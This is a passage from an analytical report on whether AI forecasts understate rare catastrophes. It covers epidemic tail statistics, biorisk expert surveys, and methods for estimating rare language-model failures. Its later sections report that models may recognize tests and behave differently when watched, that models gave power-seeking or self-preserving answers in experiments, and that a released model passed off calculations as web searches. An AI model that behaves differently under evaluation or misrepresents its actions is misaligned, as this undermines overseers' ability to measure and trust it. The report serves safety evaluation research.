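The evidence is much clearer when models give ranges. *QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested 11 models on 1,000 numerical questions, such as how large the silver shortage would be in 2025, and let them search a collection of news articles. The ranges should have contained the answer 90% of the time. Those from the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, did so 79.1% of the time, and those from the worst, DeepSeek v3.2, 61.5%. Answers therefore fell outside the ranges two to four times as often as they should have.

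For rarer outcomes, the error could be much larger. Suppose the quantities are normally distributed and a model's ranges have the right centre but are too narrow. If a range with Gemini's coverage implied a 1-in-1,000 chance of an outcome, the true chance would be about 9 in 1,000. With DeepSeek's coverage, it would be about 51 in 1,000. Real errors may not follow this pattern, but when Qin and Andriushchenko asked three models for 80%, 90% and 95% ranges, coverage fell further short at higher confidence levels.

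Coverage was also lower for large quantities. Most models captured more than 80% of answers between 1 and 10, but less than 65% of answers above 100,000. This comparison groups questions by their outcomes, so the forecaster's dilemma may explain part of the drop. Coverage also counts misses in both directions, so it does not show whether models underestimate death tolls more often than they overestimate them.

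Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Overconfident*, asked models for even wider ranges. Their questions asked for rough estimates of fixed quantities, such as how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania, with answers in powers of ten. Across several small models, ranges that should have contained the answer 99% of the time did so only about 65% of the time. The table shows the results for GPT-4o-mini, including those from a second method that derives the range from the probabilities the model assigns to each possible answer.

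| Intended coverage | Range the model states | Range from the model's probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 63% | 85% |
| 95% | 59% | 89% |
| 99% | 64% | 90% |

The stated ranges captured about the same share of answers whatever the intended coverage, with 63% at the 90% level and 64% at the 99% level. If the model had only understated a normal distribution's standard deviation, 63% coverage at the 90% level would imply 84% at the 99% level. The distribution inside the model was wider than the ranges it stated, so the same model can have a thinner tail in one use than in another. Even so, 10% of answers fell outside the 99% ranges from the second method, when only 1% should have.

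Epstein and colleagues suggest that a model uses only a random slice of its distribution for each answer. If the slice contains a share $\beta$ of the probability, a range meant to have coverage $c$ has actual coverage $\beta c$. With $\beta = 0.65$, this gives 59%, 62% and 64% at the three levels, close to the results for the stated ranges. The match is only weak support for their theory, because a model that gave much the same range whatever coverage the analyst asked for would produce a similar pattern.

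They also corrected the ranges with conformal prediction. This method measures how far the true answers fall outside the model's ranges on questions with known answers, then widens new ranges by the amount that would have captured the required share of those answers. This raised coverage close to the intended levels. But the method needs at least 99 past questions for a 99% range and 999 for a 99.9% range. It also assumes that new questions resemble the old ones, which is doubtful in an unprecedented crisis.

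People's ranges also tend to be too narrow. Both people and models may neglect unlikely values that nobody has named, but overestimate the probability of an unlikely event when a question describes it. This could explain why asking for a range and asking about a specific event can produce opposite errors.

### Generated scenarios and simulated people

Preference training, in which developers tune a model on human ratings of its answers, can make generated scenarios less varied. In its standard form, the training maximizes the average rating $r$ minus a penalty of strength $\beta$ for moving away from the original model $\pi_0$. The best model under this rule gives an output $x$ the probability

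$$\pi(x) \propto \pi_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}.$$

The earlier crisis scenario needs three unlikely turns, each with a 10% chance. If raters mildly prefer the ordinary continuation, enough to make its $e^{r/\beta}$ three times as large, the chance of each unlikely turn drops to 3.6% and the chance of the crisis drops from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 22,000. Raters who preferred surprising stories would have the opposite effect. The sampling settings described earlier can make unlikely events even rarer.

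Alur and colleagues suspect that preference training causes models to hedge when they state probabilities, while Nel suggests that it rewards answers that sound confident. Their experiments did not compare models before and after this training, so they do not directly support either explanation.

*Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Bisbee and colleagues in which language models imitated survey respondents. The models' answers matched those of real people on average but varied less.

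This could matter a great deal for the bank run. Suppose real depositors' nervousness is normally distributed, and the roughly 1 in 740 who are more than three standard deviations above the mean withdraw at the first rumour. If the simulated depositors have the right average but only 70% of the real standard deviation, about 1 in 110,000 will be nervous enough to withdraw then. A simulation of 10,000 people would probably contain no early withdrawals, when it should contain 13 or 14. If the model also simulated each depositor separately, it would miss the panic that those withdrawals could set off.

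### Panels of simulated experts

In the Delphi method, experts estimate a risk separately, read an anonymous summary of one another's reasoning, and revise their estimates. A Delphi study usually takes three to four months. Lorenz and Fritz replaced the experts with a language model playing five roles, such as a malware analyst and a compliance officer, and also had a model write the summary.

The first test measured how well such panels could predict AI agents' success rates on three cybersecurity benchmarks. The panel received the other results and a description of each agent, then estimated a missing success rate. The test used one round and averaged the five estimates. For the two frontier models, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, the correlation between predicted and actual rates was 0.91 to 0.98. The average error was 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 points for predicting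 the average of the other agents. Calibration errors, which compare average predictions with average results among similar forecasts, were 1.6 to 4.1 points.

These are good results for ordinary success rates, but they do not test the tail. An average error of 5 points is larger than any probability a tail-risk analyst is likely to care about. Two of the benchmarks each measure success on 40 tasks, so their results move in steps of 2.5 points, and a result of zero is compatible with a true rate as high as 7%. Only one of the 73 success rates lies between 0 and 1%. A panel could give 3% instead of 0.3% for every rare event and still have an excellent correlation.

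The test does include some extrapolation. On the largest benchmark, the greatest deviation occurred for an agent that outperformed every agent the panel had seen. The panelists' ranges of plausible values were also unreliable, containing the true rate in only 39–80% of cases, depending on the benchmark.

Lorenz and Fritz then repeated three studies of human experts, using two rounds. The panels often agreed with the experts on familiar quantities but diverged when they had to extrapolate. For sea-level rise from melting ice sheets by 2050 under high warming, both models' median estimates were about 65 mm, roughly half the experts' 120 mm. For the number of criminal groups that would carry out ransomware attacks with help from a highly capable AI model, the experts' median was 30 and GPT-5.1's was 27, but Claude Opus 4.1's was 175. The experts may also be wrong, but the models did not consistently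 give lower estimates than the experts did.

Discussion brought the panelists' estimates closer together but did not necessarily make them more accurate. In the ransomware study, when the same model played different roles, its estimates differed by 2.4 points on average before discussion and 0.5 points after it. When different models played the same role, the difference barely changed, from 4.8 to 4.4 points. An analyst who wants to know how uncertain an estimate is should therefore compare the answers different models give before any discussion.

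Discussion can also remove a high estimate that is correct. One question concerned the average ransom among victims who pay, which was $550,000 before any help from AI. Four of the five Claude panelists misread it as the average over all victims, including those who pay nothing, and started from about $165,000. The fifth read it correctly and estimated $575,000. After reading in the summary that one expert was much higher than the rest, that panelist cut its estimate to $275,000, explaining that it had been an outlier.

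## Would AI-assisted analysis understate biological catastrophes?

AI-assisted analysis could understate biological catastrophes, but no published study seems to have tested whether a generative model gets the frequency of very large outbreaks right. The concern that these models produce tails that are too thin is extrapolated from weather and finance. Measured epidemic death tolls have an extremely heavy tail, and flu forecasts often have ranges that are too narrow, whether or not a neural network made them. For accidental and deliberate outbreaks, analysts mostly rely on expert judgement. Experts disagree enormously, but their estimates are usually summarized as a median, which hides the disagreement.

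### The tail of epidemic deaths

*Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2020) covers 72 epidemics since 429 BC that each killed more than 1,000 people. The median death toll is 76,000 and the average is 4.9 million. The Black Death accounts for about 39% of the deaths, and without it the average would fall to 3.0 million.

They fitted a GPD to the 25 epidemics that killed at least about 200,000 people and estimated a γ of 1.62, well above 1, the value at which the mean becomes infinite. Far out in such a tail, a death toll ten times as large is only about four times rarer. Under this fit, an epidemic that kills at least about 200,000 people has about a 1-in-26 chance of killing as many as the Black Death. An exponential tail with the same average as the record would put the chance at about 1 in 22,000.

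Since an epidemic cannot kill more people than are alive, the true mean must be finite. Cirillo and Taleb therefore transformed each death toll $Y$ before fitting the tail:

$$Z = L - H \ln\frac{H-Y}{H-L},$$

where $L$ is the threshold and $H$ is the world population, 7.7 billion. $Z$ is almost equal to $Y$ for every epidemic on record, but it goes to infinity as $Y$ approaches $H$, so an unbounded distribution is appropriate for it. Converting the fit back into deaths gives a finite mean. Cirillo and Taleb report 20.1 million for epidemics above the threshold, compared with 13.9 million in the record. However, their calculation seems to use a scale parameter that they had converted to describe all 72 epidemics. With the scale they fitted above the threshold, the same formula gives about 57 million.

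*Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"* (Corral, 2020) showed that a lognormal distribution, which has a finite mean, fits the same data well. The lognormal fits significantly better than a power law unless the comparison includes only the 21 largest epidemics. The estimated power-law exponent also keeps changing as the threshold rises, as it does in simulated lognormal data.

Despite this disagreement, both distributions imply an average far above the historical 4.9 million deaths per epidemic. If deaths are capped at 7.7 billion, the average is about 14 million under Corral's lognormal and about 20 million under Cirillo and Taleb's fitted tail. An analyst who relied on the historical average would therefore probably understate the risk under either distribution.

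The data are weak, though. With 25 events, the 95% confidence interval for γ runs from about 0.6 to 2.6, which includes values below 1, where the mean is finite. When Cirillo and Taleb varied each death toll by up to 20%, γ stayed above 1, but the estimates in their sources for the 1918 flu range from 17 to 100 million deaths. They report that their conclusions also hold using all the lowest or all the highest estimates.

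The world's population has also grown. The Antonine plague of the second century killed 7.5 million people, and it would kill 283 million today if the same share of the population died despite modern medicine.

In *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021) used a larger and more recent dataset of 395 epidemics from 1600 to 1945, 182 of them with death counts. They measured intensity as deaths per year divided by the world population, and estimated a γ of 1.40. They assumed that the distribution of intensity stays the same while the number of new epidemics varies. If $P(i)$ is the chance that one epidemic stays below intensity $i$, the chance that all $n$ epidemics in a year stay below it is $P(i)^n$. They averaged this chance over the yearly counts in each 20-year period.

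By this method, an epidemic as intense as the 1918 flu had a return period of 91 years around 1918 and has one of 400 years today. A model with a constant rate gives 235 years, which understates the risk in 1918 and overstates it now. An epidemic as intense as Covid-19 has a return period of 59 years. If Covid-19 would have killed eight times as many people without lockdowns and other measures, an epidemic of that higher intensity has a return period of 209 years.

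Marani and colleagues left out epidemics after 1945 because vaccines and treatments ended many of them. Their estimates for today therefore combine the recent rate of new epidemics with the severity of mostly untreated ones, which could overstate the risk. But they also warn that environmental change could triple the rate of new diseases, which would cut the return period of a 1918-scale event to 127 years.

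Their 95% interval for the 400-year figure, 332 to 489 years, reflects only errors of up to 50% in the historical records. Sampling error in γ adds more uncertainty. By the usual formula, γ could be from about 1.0 to 1.8, which gives a range of roughly 170 to 1,700 years if the scale is held fixed. Extrapolating further is even less certain. In an earlier conference abstract, Marani and colleagues estimated that a pandemic that kills most of humanity has a return period of less than 12,000 years. If it did so within a year, it would be almost 90 times as intense as the 1918 flu, the most intense epidemic in their data.

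### Flu forecasts at surges and peaks

A forecasting model can produce heavy-tailed death tolls even if some of its intermediate outputs have thin tails. Taleb (2020), in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*, points out that deaths can follow a power law even if the growth rate of an epidemic has a thin tail. Suppose deaths grow exponentially for a time $t$, and the growth rate varies between epidemics according to an exponential distribution with mean $m$. The death toll then has a power-law tail with $\gamma = mt$. A model that learned growth rates could therefore have the right kind of tail, but small errors in those rates would greatly change its estimates of extreme death tolls. If its average growth rate were 20% too low, γ would fall from 1.62 to 1.30, and its 1-in-1,000 death toll would be about a ninth of the correct value.

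*Generative diffusion models for spatiotemporal influenza forecasting* (Lemaitre and Lessler, 2026) comes closest to testing a generative model. It describes Influpaint as the first diffusion model for infectious disease forecasting. Influpaint treats a flu season as an image, with weeks on one axis, US states on the other, and brightness showing hospital admissions. Lemaitre and Lessler trained it on 20 samples of surveillance data and 1,240 simulated seasons.

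In real-time forecasts for the 2024–25 season, Influpaint ranked first among 36 models on two measures of accuracy, but its 90% ranges contained the actual number of admissions only 52.6% of the time. In a later test on the same season, with corrected data and a finished version of the model, the ranges contained 85% of outcomes. Much of the shortfall may therefore have come from late or revised hospital reports, which Influpaint does not model, rather than from the diffusion method.

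Lemaitre and Lessler also had Influpaint generate 512 seasons from scratch, which is closer to what a tail-risk analyst needs. These seasons covered the range of admissions in three recent real seasons, but a generator that made severe seasons ten times too rare could also pass this test. The average correlation between states was 0.65 in the generated seasons, compared with 0.83 in two recent real ones. If all states were the same size and equally variable, this weaker correlation would make national admissions vary about 12% too little, and severe weeks would coincide across the country too rarely.

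Simpler methods also produce ranges that are too narrow. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) combines forecasts from about 30 teams by taking the median. *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts* (Frutos, Hines and colleagues, 2026) compared this ensemble with a baseline that starts from last week's admissions and adds random changes of the size seen in the past. The table shows how often each method's 95% ranges contained the actual admissions in states and territories.

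| Season | CDC ensemble | Simple baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 2022–23 | 81.2% | 67.8% |
| 2023–24 | 92.1% | 86.2% |
| 2024–25 | 91.4% | 77.8% |

The 2024–25 season was a modest test of extrapolation. According to *Data-driven forecasting of Flu, RSV, and COVID-19 related outcomes*, the season peaked at more than 50,000 admissions a week, compared with fewer than 30,000 in each of the previous two. Delphi, a forecasting group at Carnegie Mellon University, found that its models predicted the downturn far too early, as did the best models from other teams. Errors were about twice as large around the peak as before or after it. That comparison selects weeks by their outcomes, so the forecaster's dilemma explains some of the difference. Simple trend and baseline models did worse overall. Delphi also excluded the 2020–21 and 2021–22 seasons from its training data because they were unusually large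 or small, which is reasonable for routine forecasts but removes some of the extremes.

Other forecasts overstated peaks or had about the right uncertainty. *Improving Outbreak Forecasts Through Model Augmentation* (2025) describes a simple curve-fitting model that forecast too many cases around peaks and did worse than a naive baseline. In *Evaluation of short-term multi-target respiratory forecasts over winter 2024-25 in England*, the flu peak was the hardest part of the season to predict, but the forecasts' 90% ranges contained close to 90% of outcomes.

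There is less evidence on language models. *Understanding Key Features of Time Series Foundation Models from Epidemic Forecasting* (Jafari, Fox and colleagues, 2026) compared 17 models on US flu data and found that forecasters built on language models did worse than those designed for numerical data. But it scored only single-valued forecasts, so its results do not show which models estimated the probability of extreme outcomes accurately.

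The way an agency combines forecasts can matter as much as the models. When flu was rising in early 2025, a weighted mean of the teams' forecasts was higher and more accurate than CDC's median. Over the whole season, its national error score was 20% lower. But in 2022–23, the same kind of mean had an error score 2.3 times that of CDC's median. A few outlying forecasts move a mean more than a median, which helps when those teams foresee a surge and hurts when their forecasts are bad.

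### Accidental and deliberate outbreaks

There have been too few large human-caused outbreaks to estimate their frequency from data, so researchers ask experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology or biosecurity and 22 superforecasters on the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert estimated 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. In another scenario, where AI gave many non-experts dangerous skills, the experts thought safeguards on AI models and mandatory screening of DNA orders would cut the risk from 1.25% to 0.4%.

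Most participants expected AI to reach the virologists' level after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had reached it by April 2025. On the experts' reasoning, the 1.5% figure therefore deserves more weight than the 0.3% figure. The experts might instead have decided that the test was a poor measure of danger. Outcomes will not soon show which estimate is more accurate, because it would take about 1,000 years without such an epidemic to show with 95% confidence that the annual risk is below 0.3%.

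A later survey shows how much the forecasters disagree. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists a similar question, which also counted outbreaks that cause $1 trillion in damage. The median was again 0.3%, but a quarter of the forecasts were at or below 0.005% and a quarter were at or above 1%, which is 200 times higher.

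A policymaker who considers each forecaster equally likely to be right should use the mean of the forecasts, because expected losses depend on it. The quartiles imply that the mean is at least 0.33%, and it could be much higher. If the upper half of the forecasts followed a lognormal distribution, the mean would be about 1.4%, almost five times the median. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that when AI researchers were surveyed about the risk of AI causing human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, their median answer was 5% and their mean was 16.2%. But a single careless answer of 50% would raise the mean of 77 forecasts by 0.65 percentage points, more than twice the median forecast of biological catastrophe.

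Another approach is to break the risk into parts. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) multiplied estimates of how many people could carry out an attack, how many of them would try, and how likely an attempt would be to start an epidemic. For individuals and very small groups, this gave an annual probability of 0.15%, with a 90% range of 0.02% to 1.4%. Experts and superforecasters who reviewed the work gave a median estimate of 0.1%. The estimates draw on case studies and comparisons with other crimes, but they depend heavily on judgement.

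Here too, reporting a median leaves out part of the tail. Righetti puts the expected deaths at 2,000 a year, with a 90% range of 146 to 35,000, but 2,000 is the median of the model's simulated results. If those results are roughly lognormal, their mean is about 9,000. Righetti's range for the deaths in one such epidemic is 100,000 to 10 million, which leaves about a 5% chance of a higher toll. Of the 35 epidemics in Cirillo and Taleb's data that killed at least 100,000 people, five (14%) killed more than 10 million. Most of those began before modern medicine, so the comparison does not show that Righetti's range is too low, but it does show that the estimate depends heavily on which epidemics count as comparable.

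The question asked and the experts chosen can change the estimate even more. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 AI experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. An annual risk of 0.3% comes to only 1.5% over five years. The two figures are compatible because the larger study covered many kinds of risk and counted financial losses above $100 billion as catastrophes. But an AI-written summary that treated both as "the expert estimate of catastrophe" could be wrong by a factor of seven or more.

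There are also no tests of how a language model would handle the spread in experts' estimates, so expectations have to come from its behaviour on other subjects. If it avoided answers below 1%, even its lowest estimate would match or exceed about three-quarters of the forecasts in the 2028 survey. If it repeated the published median, it would leave out the quarter of forecasters who put the risk at 1% or more. If it played a panel of experts, their answers would probably vary too little, as simulated survey respondents' answers do.

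Forecasts from human panels can converge as well. When 65 of Parry and colleagues' forecasters answered again three months later, the median forecast fell to 0.2% and the range became much narrower. By then they had seen one another's forecasts and the results of a trial in which AI helped novices with laboratory work less than most had expected. The survey cannot separate the effect of the new evidence from the influence of the group, so the narrower range is not necessarily a better measure of the uncertainty.

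## Can rare AI failures be estimated from tests that do not contain them?

Researchers can estimate the rates of some failures that never occurred in testing, because a language model assigns a probability even to outputs it did not produce. In experiments, extrapolating from the riskiest prompts overstated risk more often than it understated it. But those experiments took their test and "deployment" prompts from the same source. When OpenAI compared its predicted failure rates for a new model with the rates in real use, every prediction that was off by more than a factor of two was too low.

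Developers typically test a language model on thousands of prompts, but the released model may process billions a day, according to Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*. By the 3/n rule, 10,000 tests without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 3 in 10,000, or 300,000 failures in a billion uses. Lowering that limit to one failure in a billion uses would take 3 billion tests without a failure.

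The rule also assumes that the tests are independent. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) describes an evaluation that drew 9,000 outputs from each model using only 90 prompts. Repeating a prompt can reveal failures that occur by chance in a small share of its outputs. But if some prompts nearly always cause a failure and others never do, 9,000 outputs without a failure provide little more evidence than 90 would, and up to 3.3% of prompts could still cause failures.

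### Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts

A refusal counts as a pass in a test whether the model had a one-in-a-hundred or a one-in-a-billion chance of complying. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured the probability that a single output shows the behaviour in question, which they call the prompt's elicitation probability. For a specific harmful sentence, they calculated it directly from the model's probabilities for each successive word. For broader behaviours, they estimated it by sampling many outputs.

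Let $p_n$ be the elicitation probability that one prompt in $n$ exceeds. To extrapolate it, Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability $p$ into a score,

$$\psi = -\ln(-\ln p),$$

which rises without limit as $p$ approaches 1. Cirillo and Taleb's transformation of death tolls has the same purpose. If the scores have an exponential tail, the score that one prompt in $n$ exceeds rises in a straight line with $\ln n$. In terms of the original probabilities, this means

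$$-\ln p_n = C\,n^{-k},$$

where $C$ and $k$ are positive constants. Jones and colleagues estimate them by fitting a line to the ten highest scores in the test.

Suppose a developer tests 1,000 prompts. One in 100 has an elicitation probability above 1 in 10^6, and the riskiest has a probability of about 1 in 10^4. Sampling one output per prompt would almost certainly produce no failure. But the exponent falls from 6 to 4 as the number of prompts rises from 100 to 1,000, and under the formula each further tenfold increase multiplies it by two-thirds again.

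| One prompt in | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 (measured) |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 (measured) |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 (forecast) |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 (forecast) |

Someone who found the riskiest of 100,000 prompts could therefore expect it to work after about 60 attempts.

This forecast depends on ten noisy values. Even if the tail is exponential, an estimate of $k$ from ten values has a standard error of about a third at best, so the last figure could be anywhere from 1 in 24 to 1 in 200. The exponential shape is also an assumption, the same one that made the Vargas storm look almost impossible. If the scores' γ is positive, the forecasts will be too low. Jones and colleagues justify their choice partly by analogy with how language models improve with training, and they suggest testing the other shapes in future work.

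A deployment can be risky even if each prompt is very unlikely to produce a harmful output. If each of 100,000 prompts has a 1-in-50,000 chance of doing so, the chance of at least one harmful output is 86%. Jones and colleagues therefore also forecast this combined risk and the share of prompts above a given danger level.

### The size and direction of the errors

The main experiment by Jones and colleagues covered 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 prompts about each one, and the researchers used sets of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the results for much larger sets. They tested versions of Claude from 2024. The table gives the average error in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means a factor of ten. The baseline fits a normal distribution to all the scores instead of a line to the ten highest.

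| Quantity forecast | Fit to the ten highest scores | Normal fit to all scores |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation probability of the riskiest prompt | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of prompts above a danger level | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one harmful output | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An error of 1.7 means that a forecast was off by a factor of 50. Many of these errors hardly mattered because the probabilities were so small, and the average difference between forecast and actual probabilities was below 0.02. The forecasts improved with larger tests. When Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the risk of the riskiest prompt among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value.

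Like other light-tailed models, the normal fit tended to underestimate extreme risk. Its estimate for the riskiest prompt was too low 72% of the time, because ordinary prompts determine its shape. The fit to the ten highest scores was too low only 34% of the time, so it usually overstated the risk. In a second experiment, Jones and colleagues varied the instructions that set up an AI assistant and measured how often it chose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. The normal fit was too low about 90% of the time in that experiment, compared with about 24% for the fit to the ten highest scores. The latter's overstatement also tended to grow as they extrapolated further, at least when they used the forecasts to choose between two models for writing attacks.

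Forecasts that tend to overstate risk can still miss some failures. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues counted any response with useful instructions as a failure. They looked at cases where every test prompt produced a failure less than half the time but some later prompt did so more than half the time. The forecasts anticipated this in 75% of cases. None of the experiments extrapolated much beyond three orders of magnitude, whereas going from 1,000 tests to a billion uses requires six.

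### Estimating probabilities too small to sample

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied a narrower problem, which they call low-probability estimation. The task is to estimate how likely a model is to produce a particular output, given the model and an exact description of the inputs it will receive. *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), where they worked, presents such estimation as a possible way to prevent worst-case behaviour, including deception by a model that behaves well only in training.

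One of their approaches is importance sampling, which draws from a distribution $q$ that makes the failure common and then corrects for the change. If $p$ is the original distribution and $x$ a sampled case, the failure probability is

$$P(\text{failure}) = E_{x \sim q}\!\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,\mathbf{1}\{x \text{ is a failure}\}\right].$$

Suppose the failure has a probability of 1 in 10 million under $p$ and 1 in 10 under $q$. Among 1,000 draws from $q$, about 100 are failures, each with an average weight of one millionth. Adding these weights and dividing by 1,000 gives the correct probability of 1 in 10 million, without the tens of millions of draws that direct counting would need.

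The method is correct on average but can be too low in almost every run. If half the failures are of a kind that $q$ makes no more common, nearly every run of 1,000 draws will give half the true probability. About one run in 20,000 will include a failure of that kind, and its estimate will be about 10,000 times too high. An analyst who runs the method once will probably get the low answer and see no sign of a problem.

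Importance sampling also requires finding examples of the failure, which may be impossible. Wu and Hilton describe a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. No one can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen hash, but the probability of getting that hash is easy to calculate by treating the output as random. So they also tried activation extrapolation, which estimates the probability of a failure from the network's activations, the internal numbers that determine its output. Their best version, Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), splits each activation vector into two parts and recombines parts from different inputs as if they were independent. This turns 65,536 real samples into more than 4 billion artificial ones.

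Wu and Hilton tested the methods on very small language models with one to four layers. Each rare event was a particular word fragment becoming the model's top choice, with a probability between $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-9}$. They established the true probabilities with 4.3 billion samples and gave each method as much computation as 65,536 samples would need. Importance sampling did best, followed by QLD. Fitting a normal distribution to the gap between the fragment's score and the top score was barely better than giving the same estimate for every event.

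### How to score estimates close to zero

Ranking such methods requires a decision about how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate. Wu and Hilton's score becomes infinite when an estimate is exactly zero, so they first adjusted each method's estimates using known true probabilities, which a developer would not have. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, proposed a score that avoids this. For a true probability $p$ and an estimate $\hat p$, it is

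$$p^{\alpha-2}\int_p^{\hat p} (t-p)\,(t+\varepsilon)^{-\alpha}\,dt.$$

A lower score is better. The small constant $\varepsilon$ keeps the penalty finite when $\hat p = 0$, and $\alpha$ sets how heavily the score penalizes underestimates. With a negligible $\varepsilon$, an $\alpha$ of 2 gives Wu and Hilton's score, and an $\alpha$ of 1.5 penalizes underestimates and overestimates equally.

| Estimate | Penalty, α = 1.5 | Penalty, α = 2 |
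|---|---|---|
| 10 times too low | 3.0 | 6.7 |
| 10 times too high | 3.0 | 1.4 |
| 1,000 times too low | 59 | 992 |
| 1,000 times too high | 59 | 5.9 |

At $\alpha = 2$, a thousandfold overestimate costs less than a tenfold underestimate, so a method can rank well by exaggerating.

On the same small models, Parulekar and Liu found that QLD mainly overestimated the events' probabilities, most of all for the rarest events. They attribute this to its independence assumption, which fails when activations contain large outliers. In the earlier example of two rivers, assuming independence made joint disasters look too rare, so the assumption can cause errors in either direction. The importance-sampling methods often found no example of the rarest events and gave an estimate of zero.

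Parulekar and Liu's own method uses multilevel splitting, which breaks a rare event into a series of more common steps. A probability of 1 in 10 million, for example, is the product of seven steps that each have a 10% chance. The method starts with a population of simulated activations and keeps those closest to producing the target output. It copies these, perturbs the copies at random, and selects again with a stricter threshold. The estimate is the product of the shares kept in each round.

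The starting population has to come from a fitted distribution, and the size of the errors depended on that distribution's tail. During tuning, the error score was typically about five times as high with a normal distribution as with a heavier-tailed Student-t. Even the Student-t version made some severe underestimates, which Parulekar and Liu traced to a mismatch in the tail. Their method was less biased than QLD on average, but its errors varied more from event to event. It did better than QLD or about as well when the score penalized overestimates and underestimates equally, but worse when underestimates were penalized much more heavily.

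All these comparisons require a reference probability, which is imprecise for the rarest events. An event with a probability of $10^{-9}$ occurs about four times in 4.3 billion samples, so its reference probability has a standard error of nearly 50% of its value.

### Estimating failures in longer outputs

Real failures usually involve whole responses, and a single prompt can produce many different responses. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often a given prompt produces a harmful one. It does this by altering the model's activations to make it less safe, sampling from the altered model, and reweighting the results.

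In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) apply a more general framework from statistical physics. They choose a measurable property $\phi$ of the output, then sample from versions of the model in which each output's probability is multiplied by $e^{-\lambda\phi}$. Different values of $\lambda$ favour different parts of the tail, and combining the samples gives estimates of probabilities under the original model. They used this method to estimate how often a small model that writes children's stories produces text that is very hard to read.

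Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, instead retrain a copy of the model to make the event more common, then use the copy for importance sampling. They tested the method on more than 300 events in two fairly small models. For events with probabilities between $10^{-7}$ and $10^{-9}$, it was on average over 800 times as efficient as direct sampling, even when training was included. In the smaller model, 95% of estimates for events below $10^{-7}$ were typically within a factor of about 16 of the true probability. In the same paper, Dorman and colleagues' method found no examples of events rarer than about $10^{-5}$.

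These methods estimate the probability of an event the analyst has already defined, for a given prompt or input distribution. Developers cannot use them to learn which events to look for or which prompts users will send.

### Failures that the test prompts leave out

Jones and colleagues used a language model to write both their test prompts and the prompts that stood in for deployment. Their experiments therefore show what happens when the number of prompts grows, but not when the kind of prompt changes. Pernice and Aranguri suggest in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts* that the pattern Jones and colleagues found may reflect the mix of prompts in a dataset more than the behaviour of the tested model. If so, a different mix could change both the slope and the forecast.

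Generated prompts may be less varied than real ones, as simulated survey answers are. Suppose one real prompt in 10,000 is of a kind the prompt-writing model never produces, such as a request in a mixture of two rare dialects, and 1% of those prompts cause a failure. Users would see 1,000 failures per billion uses. Generating more test prompts would not reveal these failures, and neither would a line fitted to the riskiest prompts of other kinds. Generated prompts can also overstate risk, since a model instructed to write attacks will produce more dangerous prompts than ordinary users do.

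Real conversations are not always representative either. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues predicted how often OpenAI's models would misbehave using either recent ChatGPT conversations or WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024 (*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, 2026). The average error was a factor of 1.75 with the recent conversations and 2.44 with the older ones. The loss of accuracy was fairly small, but the failures were common enough to appear in both datasets.

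A model may also behave differently when it recognizes a test. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts as tests or real use. It classified as tests at least 98.9% of the transcripts from every group of conventional tests and 5.4% of those from real use. If a model recognized 99% of tests and avoided a certain failure in all of those, only about 100 of 10,000 tests could reveal the failure. If none of those 100 did, the upper limit would rise from 300,000 failures in a billion uses to 30 million.

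A model's ability to recognize tests does not prove that it uses the ability in this way. But GPT-5.2's written reasoning contained mentions of being tested in 1.2% to 26.8% of samples from alignment tests, depending on the group of tests, compared with 0.018% in real use.

### Predicted and observed failure rates

Williams and colleagues' main method avoids most of the signs that a model is being tested. They took real conversations with an earlier model, removed the last reply, and had the new model write a replacement. An automated grader then counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After the new model's release, they applied the same grader to its real conversations and compared the rates.

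For GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, 12 of the 20 predictions were too low, seven were too high and one was correct to the precision reported. That split could easily be chance, but the largest errors were all underestimates. Five predictions were too low by more than a factor of two, and none was too high by more than a factor of 1.5. The table gives those five and the largest overestimate, in cases per 100,000 replies.

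| Misbehaviour | Predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Passing off a calculation as a web search | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Extremist content | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Presenting invented facts as true | 127.2 | 322.3 |
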